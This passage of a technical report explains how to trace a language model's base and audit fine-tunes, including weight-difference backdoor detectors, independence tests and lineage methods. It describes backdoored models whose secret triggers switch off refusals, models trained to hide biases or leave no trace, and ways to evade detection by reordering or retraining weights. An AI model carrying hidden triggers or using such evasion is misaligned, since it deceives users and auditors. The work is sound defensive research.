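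Developers can protect themselves by keeping their own copy of the model or by setting the revision parameter to a commit hash, which identifies one exact version. If an attacker takes over the name, their repository won't contain that version, so the download fails instead of delivering the wrong model. SC Media reports that Unit 42 recommends searching default arguments, comments and built-in documentation, as well as loading calls, to find the names that need this protection. Banyongrakkul and colleagues treated matches in comments as errors, which makes sense for counting the models a program loads. Security reviewers have a reason to include them, because someone may later copy a name from a comment into working code.

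The model cards that Stalnaker and colleagues examined identified base models by name, so if someone else takes over a base model's name, a derived model's card may point to a model that had no part in making it. A commit hash in an application's code doesn't prevent this.

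## Separating a fine-tune from its base model in the weights

Suppose the online shop has downloaded the company's support model and the laboratory's base-7b, and wants to know which supplier each part of the support model came from. Most of a model's weights form matrices, tables of numbers by which the model multiplies its input at each step. The answer therefore depends on what each way of deriving a model does to a matrix W.

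### What each operation does to a matrix

Adapters are the easiest case. The usual kind, LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation), leaves W alone and adds the product of two much smaller matrices. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, write this as

ΔW = sBA

where s is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 numbers. For an adapter of rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, which makes 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. As long as they stay in their own file, the boundary between the two suppliers is the boundary between two files. The weak point is the link between those files, since Cesarano and Monperrus note that no dependency resolver tracks which base an adapter needs.

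The file boundary disappears if someone adds sBA to W and saves the result. The product BA has as many numbers as W and can alter all of them. Full fine-tuning also changes the matrix in place. In both cases, an analyst who has the base can recover the change by subtraction:

ΔW = W_derived − W_base

If a weight was 0.8 in the base model and is 1.3 in the derived model, the company's training added 0.5. The 1.3 combines both suppliers' work, whereas a line of code in a modified library usually comes from one author or the other. In *TopoTuner* (2026), full fine-tuning on school mathematics problems changed only 15% to 31% of the weights by more than a millionth, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. But the nearly unchanged weights aren't a separate third-party component, because the model uses all its weights together to produce every answer.

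Subtraction works only with the right version of the right base model, and identifying an undeclared base takes other methods. If the laboratory has since replaced the weights under the same name, ΔW will include the laboratory's own changes. Even with the right version, ΔW is only the total change. If the contractor merges the shop's adapter into the support model, subtracting base-7b gives the company's change plus the contractor's, and the analyst needs a copy of company/support-7b to separate them. Subtraction is meaningless for a distilled model, which need not share any weights with the model it imitates.

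Merging loses more information. A simple merge of models A and B is

W_merged = ½(W_A + W_B)

An analyst cannot recover the parents from a merged matrix alone, because a merged weight of 0.6 could be the average of 0.4 and 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7, or infinitely many other pairs. An analyst who also knows the merge formula and one parent can calculate the other, which for an equal average is 2W_merged − W_A. Tang and colleagues give the general form for adapters as a sum in which each ΔW has its own multiplier, which may also be unknown. Some merging tools also drop small changes or resolve conflicts between positive and negative ones, so the result no longer exactly matches a simple sum of the parents.

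Quantization adds a rounding error to each weight. Suppose a format can store only multiples of 0.1, and fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.43 to 0.46. The quantized model contains 0.5, so subtracting the original base gives a change of 0.07 instead of 0.03. If fine-tuning had raised the weight to 0.44, the quantized model would contain 0.4, and the change would appear to be −0.03 instead of 0.01. In this second case, quantizing the base in the same way before subtracting gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, which hides the change.

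Ordinary storage formats also round weights. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) compared released models before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), a training stage that teaches a model to prefer some answers to others. In four of them, which use a common 16-bit format, 48% to 79% of the weights were identical. Shiromani then repeated one model's DPO stage at higher precision and rounded the result to 16 bits. Rounding restored about 48% of the weights to their old values, but it changed a measure of the update's effect on the model's outputs by only 3%. Rounding can therefore hide many small weight changes from an analyst while the change in behaviour survives.

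### Why separable weights do not give separable behaviour

Recovering ΔW exactly still doesn't show which behaviour came from the company. Consider a single unit of a neural network that outputs

max(0, wx − 1)

so that it stays at zero until wx exceeds 1. Let the input x be 1.

| Weight in use | w | wx − 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base alone | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Change alone | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
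| Base plus change | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Neither the base nor the change produces any output alone, but together they produce 0.3. Adding the change to the base raises the output by 0.3, and so does adding the base to the change. Crediting each supplier with the difference its part makes would therefore give a total of 0.6, twice the actual output. An analyst could adopt the convention of splitting the 0.3 equally, but nothing in the model determines that split.

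The effect of a change also depends on the base. If the base weight were 0.4, the same change of 0.5 would give w = 0.9 and an output of 0. Testing the contractor's adapter on one base model therefore doesn't show what the adapter would do on another.

Within a single matrix multiplication, the contributions of the base weights and the fine-tune add together. For an input a, the derived matrix produces W_base·a + ΔW·a, and an analyst can calculate both terms. The two contributions can no longer be separated this way after the next threshold, and a language model has many layers of thresholds. Once one layer's output changes, every later layer, including those with unchanged weights, receives a different input than it would in the base model.

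A programmer can run a library function alone, for example by calling a urllib3 function from a short test program, and the result will hold in any application that supplies the same inputs and settings. The shop can't test a ΔW this way because it isn't a working model without its base. It can compare its support model's answers with and without the contractor's adapter, but this tests the adapter in combination with that model.

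Two adapters that each work well alone can also fail together, and Tang and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. Their changes may cancel each other out, or reinforce each other so strongly that the model gets worse at other tasks. One adapter may also alter the internal signals that the other was trained to use, even when the two sets of weight changes have almost nothing in common. Comparing only the adapter files could miss that conflict.

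### WeightWatch: monitoring the largest changes

ΔW cannot be run alone, but an auditor can use it to find where to look in the running model. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes a tool that does this, called WeightWatch, which needs the base model but none of the fine-tuning data. WeightWatch monitors activations, the lists of numbers that a model passes from layer to layer for each token (a word or part of a word).

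1. Calculate ΔW for two matrices in each layer, the ones that write the layer's results into the activations.
2. Split each ΔW into simple patterns by singular value decomposition: ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … In each term, v is a pattern in the matrix's input, u is the direction in which the change pushes the activations when that pattern occurs, and σ is the strength of the push.
3. Keep the 20 directions u with the largest σ from each matrix, or 40 per layer.
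4. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For every token, measure the cosine similarity between the activations and each direction, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Record the lowest and highest value for each direction.
5. Flag a new conversation if any token falls outside the recorded range for any direction, and then widen the range to include it.

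The decomposition also shows an adapter's rank. If someone has merged a rank-8 adapter into a model, at most eight values of σ in each matrix are above zero, apart from rounding. Two such adapters from different contractors can produce up to sixteen, but the decomposition doesn't match patterns to contractors.

The false alarm rate depends on how many ordinary conversations the auditor has. If n conversations are of the same kind, the newest has a 2/n chance of having the lowest or highest value in a given direction. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, that is 4%. The calculation no longer holds if users start asking about something new, since harmless conversations may then fall outside the old range.

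Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine backdoor setups in which a model complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a secret trigger.

| How the backdoor was trained | Setups | Triggered completions flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 5 | 100% in four, 66.67% in one | 0.20–0.42% |
| Full fine-tuning | 3 | 93.33–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback | 1 | 99.81% | 0.70% |

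The paper summarises its nine results as 93% to 100%, but one setup fell below that range. The paper attributes this to the setup's trigger words, two of which, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations. In a repeat test with rarer triggers, WeightWatch still flagged only 69.70% of completions, so common words can explain little of the shortfall. The quality of the test models also matters. An earlier set of fully fine-tuned models, which often wrote incoherent text, gave average rates of 99%, 56% and 73% for the three kinds of trigger.

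WeightWatch's results varied more for models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge of a topic. It had to flag questions about the removed topic. It flagged 95.42% of completions for a model trained to block harmful content, 91% for one trained to forget Harry Potter, and 36.21% for one trained to forget hazardous biology and computer security. Its false alarm rate was at most 1.79%.

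Zhong and Raghunathan also tried WeightWatch without subtracting the base model's weights, decomposing the fine-tuned matrices themselves. On the five models trained with poisoned feedback, this flagged 7%, 43%, 45%, 100% and 100% of triggered completions, with about 10% false alarms, so the 7% is no better than flagging at random. The standard method had flagged at least 99% for each of the five. Without subtraction, the largest patterns in a matrix may have little to do with the fine-tuning.

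Auditors can also use the directions to find out what a supplier's training emphasised. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three instruction-tuned models, OLMo, Qwen and Llama, and had a language model summarise the conversations that scored highest and lowest along each direction. Summaries for 26 of Qwen's directions mentioned emoji, compared with two for Llama and one for OLMo. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The counts correctly ranked Qwen first but put the other two in the wrong order, so an auditor should treat them as hints about which behaviour to test.

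Suppose the shop's assistant gives a strange answer. The shop could compute one set of directions from the company's fine-tune and another from the contractor's adapter, then check which set the activations matched unusually well. A match would give the shop a reason to question that supplier, but it would not prove that the supplier's training caused the answer, because the activations depend on all the weights. Monitoring also can't reveal a backdoor before someone uses its trigger.

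### Putting the difference into words

Other methods from 2025 and 2026 are meant to describe a fine-tune without needing an input that triggers its behavior. Training on a narrow subject can slightly change how a model processes unrelated text, and these methods use that change. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) introduced the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which averages the difference between the base and fine-tuned models' activations over the first few tokens of ordinary texts and translates the result into words.

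Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only the models' outputs. Before writing a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. For each token v and preceding text x, Diff Mining calculates

Δ(v, x) = score in the fine-tune − score in the base

It does this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and ranks tokens by how many of these lists they appear in.

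Kocher and colleagues applied it to a model with 70 billion parameters that other researchers had trained to have 52 odd biases and then to hide them. One bias was to add chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The top tokens included "chocolate" and others related to at least a third of the biases. Kocher and colleagues already knew the 52 biases when they matched tokens to them. An auditor without that list would find "chocolate" a useful clue, but might not connect "Tech" or "math" to a bias. The choice of text also matters, since a bias about colour words in Spanish answers appeared only when Kocher and colleagues used Spanish or multilingual texts.

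*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares these approaches on the same backdoored models, all made from a 4-billion-parameter base. It also translates the main directions of ΔW into words. The simplest method applies the model's final scoring step directly to a direction, ignoring the remaining layers. A better method first estimates how those layers would transform the direction. In one test, the trigger made the model mention whales in its answers. The table gives the best rank of a whale-related word among 72,558 candidates. The last column is for a version of the model whose training also penalised such words on prompts without the trigger.

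| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor trained to leave no trace |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, translated directly | 28 | 17 |
| Weights, allowing for later layers | 1 | 1 |
| Activations (ADL, translated directly) | 131 | 13,983 |
| Outputs (Diff Mining) | 1 | 8,582 |

In eleven of twelve such settings, the best weight method put a relevant word among its first ten. This result is useful for comparing methods, but it is not a detection rate, because the researchers had to choose the relevant words in advance. An auditor would have to recognise the important word in the list without knowing what to look for.

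The paper's controls show that an auditor could easily misread such a list. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For an adapter that made the model obey harmful requests, refusal words ranked as high for the harmless control as for the backdoored model. An auditor could tell from these words that training had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

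Weight comparison also requires both models to keep their internal units in the same order. Swapping two units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the model's answers unchanged. But if their outgoing weights were 3 and 5, subtracting the original weights from the new ones gives differences of +2 and −2. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that such reordering prevented the weight methods from detecting backdoors, but didn't prevent ADL or Diff Mining from doing so. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest checking whether ΔW is suspiciously large, which would reveal the reordering but not undo it.

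### Comparing the change with what the customer ordered

A customer who commissions a fine-tune wants the model to change, so finding a difference isn't enough. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave a language model a short brief stating what the update was supposed to change and a one-page summary of the weight change, ΔW. The updates were fine-tunes of a code-writing model with 270 million parameters. In the backdoored ones, a secret phrase made the model write code that sent web requests to an address ending in .invalid instead of .test. One revealing row in the summary showed that the update raised the score of "invalid" where the model was about to write "test".

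The reviewing model, GPT-6 Astra, flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and 7 of 320 clean ones. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirection, the model flagged none of the 47, and when the brief allowed the redirection, it flagged only one. These checks are good evidence that the verdicts depended on both the weights and the customer's instructions. However, a simple script that looked for new words in web addresses did nearly as well, and Bulut could not show that the language model was better.

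The same review flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters. A likely reason is that these adapters changed only the attention matrices, so the half of the summary taken from another part of the last layer was empty. An adapter in its own file is more clearly separated from its base model than any other derived model, but in this test its contents were harder to interpret than a change spread through the full set of weights.

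Bulut also ran the base and the update on six example tasks, without the trigger, and gave the reviewer a summary of how their output scores differed. With this summary, the reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 adapters. Comparing outputs is therefore a sensible first step for a shop that can run both models, and it takes only twelve runs per update. But Petrowitsch and colleagues' results suggest that a supplier could train a backdoor to evade this comparison, so the shop has a reason to examine the weights as well.

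Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes in plain language. With the adapter, the model could report hidden behaviours and newly learned facts. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that a language model asked to describe differences in behaviour did about as well as a more complex method based on internal features. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for a backdoor's trigger in the weight change, using clean fine-tunes of the same base model as a reference for normal changes.

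### Long further training

Most of these tests used short fine-tunes. Zhong and Raghunathan trained their own fully fine-tuned backdoors on 1,252 examples, and Bulut's updates used between 900 and 5,400. Kocher and colleagues diluted the fine-tuning data with up to twice as much general text, and Diff Mining still worked better than ADL. But diluting a short fine-tune is different from training a model for hundreds of thousands more steps, as a company might do to teach it a new language or profession. The instruction-tuned models that Zhong and Raghunathan audited come closest to this, but in those models they were looking for broad habits rather than a planted behaviour.

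Shiromani's measurements suggest why long training may be harder to interpret. The middle column below gives the size of ΔW relative to the size of all the weights before that stage, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The last column compares the effect of ΔW on the model's outputs with that of a random change of the same size.

| Training stage | Size of the change | Effect compared with a random change |
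|---|---|---|
| Long stretch of pretraining | 37–38% | 0.8–0.95 times |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 times |
| Reinforcement learning from the base | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 times |
| DPO | about 0.01–0.1% | 378–22,570 times |

Subtracting the base weights works just as well after long training, but the difference is much larger and affects the outputs no more than random noise of the same size would. A planted change as large as a typical DPO update, say 0.1%, would be about 1/370 the size of a 37% change made by further pretraining. It might not appear among the 20 largest patterns in any matrix. This is an inference from the sizes, since Shiromani did not test backdoor detection. A small change could still stand out if it were concentrated in a few directions.

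Intermediate copies of the model would reduce the problem. Shiromani could measure each training stage separately because the developers of models such as Olmo had published a copy from before each one. If the company in the shop's supply chain kept a copy from just before its final fine-tuning, the shop could subtract that copy instead of base-7b and examine only the last stage. The earlier training would still need its own review, but it would no longer obscure the smaller changes made after it.

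## Detecting a base model that was not declared

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released a coding model called Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that the launch materials presented it as a new model from Cursor and named no outside base. Cursor credited the model's quality to continued pretraining, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's new coding model Composer 2 is here*. That term implies an earlier model but doesn't identify who made it. The base model was Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

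According to a post in the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, users found out that Composer 2 was built on Kimi from a leaked model name in the OpenAI base URL, the address to which a program sends its requests. The post also quoted Kimi's licence, which requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the Kimi name prominently.

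Cursor then confirmed the link. Lee Robinson, a vice president at the company, told Dataconomy that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model and that Cursor was following the licence. Co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi. Moonshot's Kimi account said that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). By both companies' accounts, then, the use was licensed, although Cursor had not declared it. Cursor has since named the base, for example in Rush's post *A technical report on Composer 2*.

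The discovery came from the name in that address, not from the model's weights, and a different name would have removed the clue. Outsiders could not have examined the weights, since VentureBeat saw no sign that Cursor was offering Composer 2 outside its own product. Chen and colleagues likewise found the undeclared bases on Hugging Face through public documents. If nobody has written the base's name anywhere, an analyst has to compare the models themselves.

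### Ranking the true order among shuffled ones

A model trained from scratch starts with its own random weights. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the derived model keeps traces of the base's random initial weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) calls two models independent if they started from separate random weights, even if both were later trained on the same data.

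Their test relies on the hidden units inside each layer. Although their order doesn't affect a model's answers, fine-tuning leaves it alone, so unit 57 of a fine-tune still resembles unit 57 of its base. In an independent model, unit 57 resembles it no more than any other unit does. The test works as follows:

1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are, comparing unit 1 with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on.
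2. Shuffle the units of one model at random and measure the similarity again.
3. Repeat the shuffle T times.
4. Count the shuffled copies that are at least as similar to the other model as the original was. Call this number k.

The result is a p-value, the probability of a match this good between independent models:

p = (1 + k) / (T + 1)

Suppose the online shop compares company/support-7b with laboratory/base-7b and makes 99 shuffled copies. The distance between the two models is 12, and the shuffled copies are all at distances between 80 and 83. None is as close as the original, so k = 0 and p = 1/100 = 0.01. If the shop instead tested an unrelated model at a distance of 81.4, 59 of the shuffled copies might be closer, and p would be 60/100 = 0.60. For independent models, the original order is just another random order, so it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking.

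With 99 shuffles, p cannot fall below 0.01, and one unrelated pair in 100 will reach that value by chance, which is a problem when comparing a model with hundreds of possible bases. Zhu and colleagues therefore also use a faster measure. They match each unit in one model one-to-one with a similar unit in the other and check whether the matching preserves the original order. The distribution of this measure for independent models is known, so they can calculate very small p-values without shuffling and combine the results from all layers.

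| Compared with Llama 2 7B | Derived from it? | p from 99 shuffles | p from pairing units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | No | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Code Llama 7B | Yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

The full experiment covered 21 public models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs. The hardest case was probably Llemma, a mathematics model fine-tuned from Code Llama, which was itself fine-tuned from Llama 2. Together, the two rounds of fine-tuning added 750 billion tokens of training, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's own training. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B.

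Composer 2 went through more additional training than Llemma. If the base accounted for a quarter of the total compute, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the base's training. But compute is a poor measure of how far the weights moved. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning, and in Shiromani's measurements reinforcement learning changed the weights by less than 0.2%. The test might well work on Composer 2, but checking would require access to its weights.

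The guarantee against false positives requires only that one of the two models was trained with a method that treats all hidden units alike, as standard methods do. A laboratory that suspects another company of using its base model can therefore rely on a low p-value without trusting that company's account of its training. A high p-value is less reliable, because the company can defeat this version of the test by reordering the units after fine-tuning.

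### When someone has reordered the units

Zhu and colleagues' second test is for disguised models. In many current language models, each layer contains a block that passes the same input through two matrices and multiplies their outputs unit by unit. Anyone who reorders the units of one matrix has to reorder those of the other in the same way, or the model's answers will change.

The test pairs the units of the two models twice, once by the outputs of the first matrix and once by those of the second. It then checks whether the two pairings agree. Suppose a supplier moves units 1, 2 and 3 to positions 3, 1 and 2. Both matrices then give the pairing 3, 1, 2. For unrelated models, one matrix might give 2, 3, 1 and the other 1, 3, 2, because neither pairing reflects a real relationship.

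This test gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for all the related pairs. The researchers also rearranged the weights of a copy of Vicuna without changing its answers. The ordinary pairing test missed the relationship (p = 0.69), but the second test still gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷. The p-values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be, but the researchers have no proof that this always holds.

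They also tried a disguise that takes more compute, replacing each of Vicuna's 32 blocks in turn with a randomly initialised one and training it to imitate the original. The test still recognised every retrained block, with a highest value of about 10⁻²⁶. A determined supplier could try other changes, and nobody can list them all in advance.

Training two models on the same data doesn't appear to cause false matches. In one experiment, two OLMo models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. At four points during training, the second test gave p-values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. The 0.03 could be due to chance, since four independent tests on unrelated models have an almost one in five chance of giving at least one p-value below 0.05.

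### Finding one model's layers inside another

The second test also works on single blocks, even if the two models differ in size, which makes it the nearest counterpart to finding a library inside an app. Meta reported that it had made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, that is, by removing parts of it. Zhu and colleagues compared each of the 32 blocks of the 8B model with each of the 28 blocks of the 3B model, and counted a match when the p-value was below 0.0001. At that threshold, 896 comparisons between unrelated blocks should produce about 0.09 false matches.

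All 28 blocks of the small model matched blocks of the large model, in the same order. The unmatched blocks of the large model were numbers 11, 17, 23 and 29, so Meta seems to have removed one block in every six from that part of the model. The remaining blocks had also shrunk from 14,336 hidden units to 8,192. In the first block, the remaining units came from throughout the original block rather than from one end.

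The test matched only 13 of the 16 blocks in the smaller Llama 3.2-1B, although Meta had pruned this model from the same source. The test can therefore miss an inherited block, much as library detectors miss heavily shrunk code.

StripedHyena-Nous-7B is a better example of mixed origin, because its makers took only some layers from Mistral-7B. Within its first block, the attention matrices showed strong signs of coming from Mistral (values as low as 10⁻¹⁸⁹), while two of the three matrices in the next part of the block did not (0.52 and 0.72). An analyst can therefore draw a boundary between suppliers inside a model when whole matrices have different origins. Later training may have changed all of the matrices, so the boundary shows where they came from but not who is responsible for their present contents.

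### Ancestry and family trees from weights

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid pairing individual units. In the simplest kind of block, one matrix W_in feeds the hidden units and another, W_out, reads from them. Their method multiplies the two:

M = W_out W_in

Reordering the hidden units cannot change this product. Suppose a block has one input, one output and two hidden units, with incoming weights 2 and 1 and outgoing weights 3 and 5. The product is 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11. Swapping the units gives 1 × 5 + 2 × 3, which is also 11. Doubling the first incoming weight and halving the first outgoing weight gives 4 × 1.5 + 1 × 5 = 11, so this rescaling does not disguise the block either.

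The products of independent models still have something in common, because training tends to concentrate values along the diagonal of M in any network whose blocks add corrections to a running signal. Thakur and Khoury subtract the average of the diagonal:

R = M − (tr(M) / d) I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries of M, d is the number of rows, and I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The centered residual signature is R scaled to length 1. The lineage score is the average cosine similarity between the signatures of matching blocks. In tests on small language models, the subtraction reduced the apparent similarity of unrelated models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

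In comparisons with Llama 2 7B, its chat version scored 0.995, Vicuna 0.996 and Code Llama 0.336. The highest score among seven unrelated models with the same dimensions was 0.0004. The paper's text gives a limit of 0.00005, which is inconsistent with its table, but either figure is far below the related models' scores. Code Llama's lower score shows that long further training weakens the signal. The method takes about five milliseconds per pair of small models, 76 times less than the next-fastest method that withstood the same attempts at disguise, so it could suit a first search through many candidates.

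The method works only if the two models have the same number of layers and the same width, so it couldn't have linked Llama 3.2-3B to its source. Deliberate evasion may also be possible with little loss of performance. In one attack on a small test network, lowering the score to the level of unrelated models reduced performance by only 1.5%, although pushing it reliably below that level reduced performance by 12%.

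These tests are symmetric, so they can show that models A and B are related but not whether A came from B, B from A, or both from C. MoTHer (Horwitz and colleagues, 2025) uses weights to recover a whole family tree, including which model came from which. According to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026), MoTHer links models whose weights are close together. It takes the direction of each link from kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values the weights contain, and then finds the tree with the best total.

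### Reconstructing a tree from probabilities

Customers of a fine-tuned model often don't receive its weights, because the supplier runs the model and sells access to it. Some of these services return the probability the model assigned to each token, and TRACE-Edge, a method by Ogawa and colleagues, uses only these probabilities.

Fine-tuning a model on a task raises the probability that it gives to that task's example answers, and models derived from it tend to inherit the increase. For a task τ, a possible parent f and a model m, TRACE-Edge calculates

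δ_τ = average log-probability of the answers in m − the same average in f

If f is the true parent, exactly one task should have a clearly positive δ, the task that separates the two models. The others should be near zero. TRACE-Edge turns this into a score:

s = largest δ − max(second-largest δ, |smallest δ|)

Suppose each fine-tuning raises the value for its own task by 0.5 and leaves the other tasks unchanged. Someone fine-tunes a base model on mathematics and then on translation. The table lists scores for four candidate parents of the resulting translation model.

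| Candidate parent | δ, mathematics | δ, translation | δ, summaries | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mathematics model (true parent) | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The base model | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A sibling, trained on mathematics and then summaries | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| A child of the translation model, trained on summaries | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The last row shows how the method determines direction. A child has an increase that its parent lacks, so swapping the two reverses the sign. TRACE-Edge computes s for every ordered pair and chooses the tree with the highest total.

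Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees, most with seven models, from three base models and seven tasks. TRACE-Edge named the correct parent for 74% of the models when it used the actual training examples. Random guessing would achieve about 17%, while always naming the original base as the parent achieved 32%. With new examples of the same tasks, TRACE-Edge's accuracy fell to 56%, and on the trees that started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model it fell to 23%, worse than always naming the base.

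The main test was also run under favourable conditions, since the analyst knew the original base and all the tasks, no model was missing from the tree, and there were no merges. The online shop would meet some of these conditions for the contractor's adapter, because it supplied the support conversations itself, but it wouldn't have the company's training examples for support-7b. Weights are much better evidence where they are available. Simply comparing distances between weights recovered every link in all 25 trees, though not the directions of the links.

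### Comparing answers

Many services return only text. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same random prompts to several models and compare the first token of each answer. Their similarity measure is the share of prompts on which two models choose the same token:

μ = matching tokens / prompts

A value of μ means little without a comparison, because all competent models agree on some prompts. The test therefore also measures how often the suspected derivative agrees with control models, which are known not to be its ancestors. If support-7b agrees with base-7b on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 1,200, the shares are 50% and 40%. The test reports a derivation only if the candidate base model's share is significantly higher than every control's, after correction for multiple comparisons.

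On two collections with over 600 models in total, the test reached a precision of 90% to 95% and a recall of 80% to 90% with 3,000 prompts per model. Using more prompts improved recall but reduced precision. On the larger collection, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts changed recall from 56% to 77% and precision from 95% to 92%. With enough prompts, the test begins to detect real similarities that have causes other than derivation.

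The choice of controls matters even more. Precision on the larger collection fell below 10% with only four controls drawn at random. The controls have to include models built for the same purpose as the one being tested, because a medical model, for example, may agree with another medical model far more often than with any general one. The researchers also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test.

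A more basic objection to comparing outputs is that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a base model and its derivative, as *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) found. Zhu and colleagues also found that the outputs of Llama 2 differed less from those of the unrelated Llama 1 than from those of Vicuna, Code Llama or Llemma, which all descend from Llama 2.

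Kuditipudi and colleagues' method looks for traces of the order of a base model's training data. Language models memorise recent examples slightly better than earlier ones, and a fine-tune inherits this pattern from its base. The developer of the base takes examples from its training data and checks whether the suspected model gives higher probabilities to those that came later. Developers normally shuffle their data at random, so an independently trained model should not show this pattern, even if it was trained on exactly the same texts.

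The correlation is tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but becomes clear over many examples. In tests on over 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two model families with published training data, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six. The method can also work when the service returns only text, by estimating the probabilities from the model's answers. It revealed a probable error in the documentation of a Pythia base model that researchers often use. The model was supposedly trained on a version of the data without duplicates, but it matched the order of the version that still contained them, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

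The main obstacle is that the test requires the base model's training data in its original order. Most developers don't publish this, so usually only the base model's developer can run the test. For example, Moonshot, unlike Cursor's users, could in principle have used it to look for Kimi K2.5 in Composer 2.

### How this differs from recognising libraries

| What the analyst can obtain | Method | What else it needs | What it can show |
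|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of both models | Independence tests | For the exact version, the same architecture | A shared start, and in the second version which blocks match |
| Weights of both models | Centered residual signatures | Unrelated models of the same depth and width | A shared ancestor |
| Weights of a whole family | MoTHer | – | A tree with directions |
| Token probabilities | TRACE-Edge | The original base, the tasks and examples of each | A tree with directions |
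| Token probabilities or text | Palimpsestic inference | The base's training data, in order | Descent from that base |
| Text | Model Provenance Testing | Suitable control models | The most likely parent |

Most of these methods, like most library detectors, need a reference copy to compare with. MoTHer, like LibD, can work without one because it compares the members of a family with each other. But if a base model was never public, an analyst can at most recognise that several models are related.

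A match between weights is stronger evidence than a match between pieces of code. Two programmers can independently write the same short method, but two random initializations will practically never produce the same millions of weights. This is why the p-values for models are so small, while library detectors produced so many false matches in Pan and colleagues' tests. The comparison somewhat favors the model tests, because the apps in Pan and colleagues' tests were realistically obfuscated, while most of the models here were public ones that nobody had tried to hide.

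Disguise is also less common in models than in apps. R8 routinely renames and shrinks the code of ordinary apps, but fine-tuning does not reorder hidden units. Someone who reorders them probably wants to hide something, and the second independence test can detect the relationship anyway.

Identifying the version is difficult in both fields. Two revisions of a base model have the same random initial weights, so an independence test would link a fine-tune to both. An analyst could subtract each revision's weights from the fine-tune's and see which difference is smaller, but only if they had kept both revisions.

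When an app shares code with a published library, it is usually obvious that the app used the library. Two models may both be finished products, and a symmetric test then doesn't show which company used the other's work. Release dates can settle many cases, but they help less when both models could come from a third one, published or not. The same problem occurs with copied code.

### Dependencies that leave no shared weights

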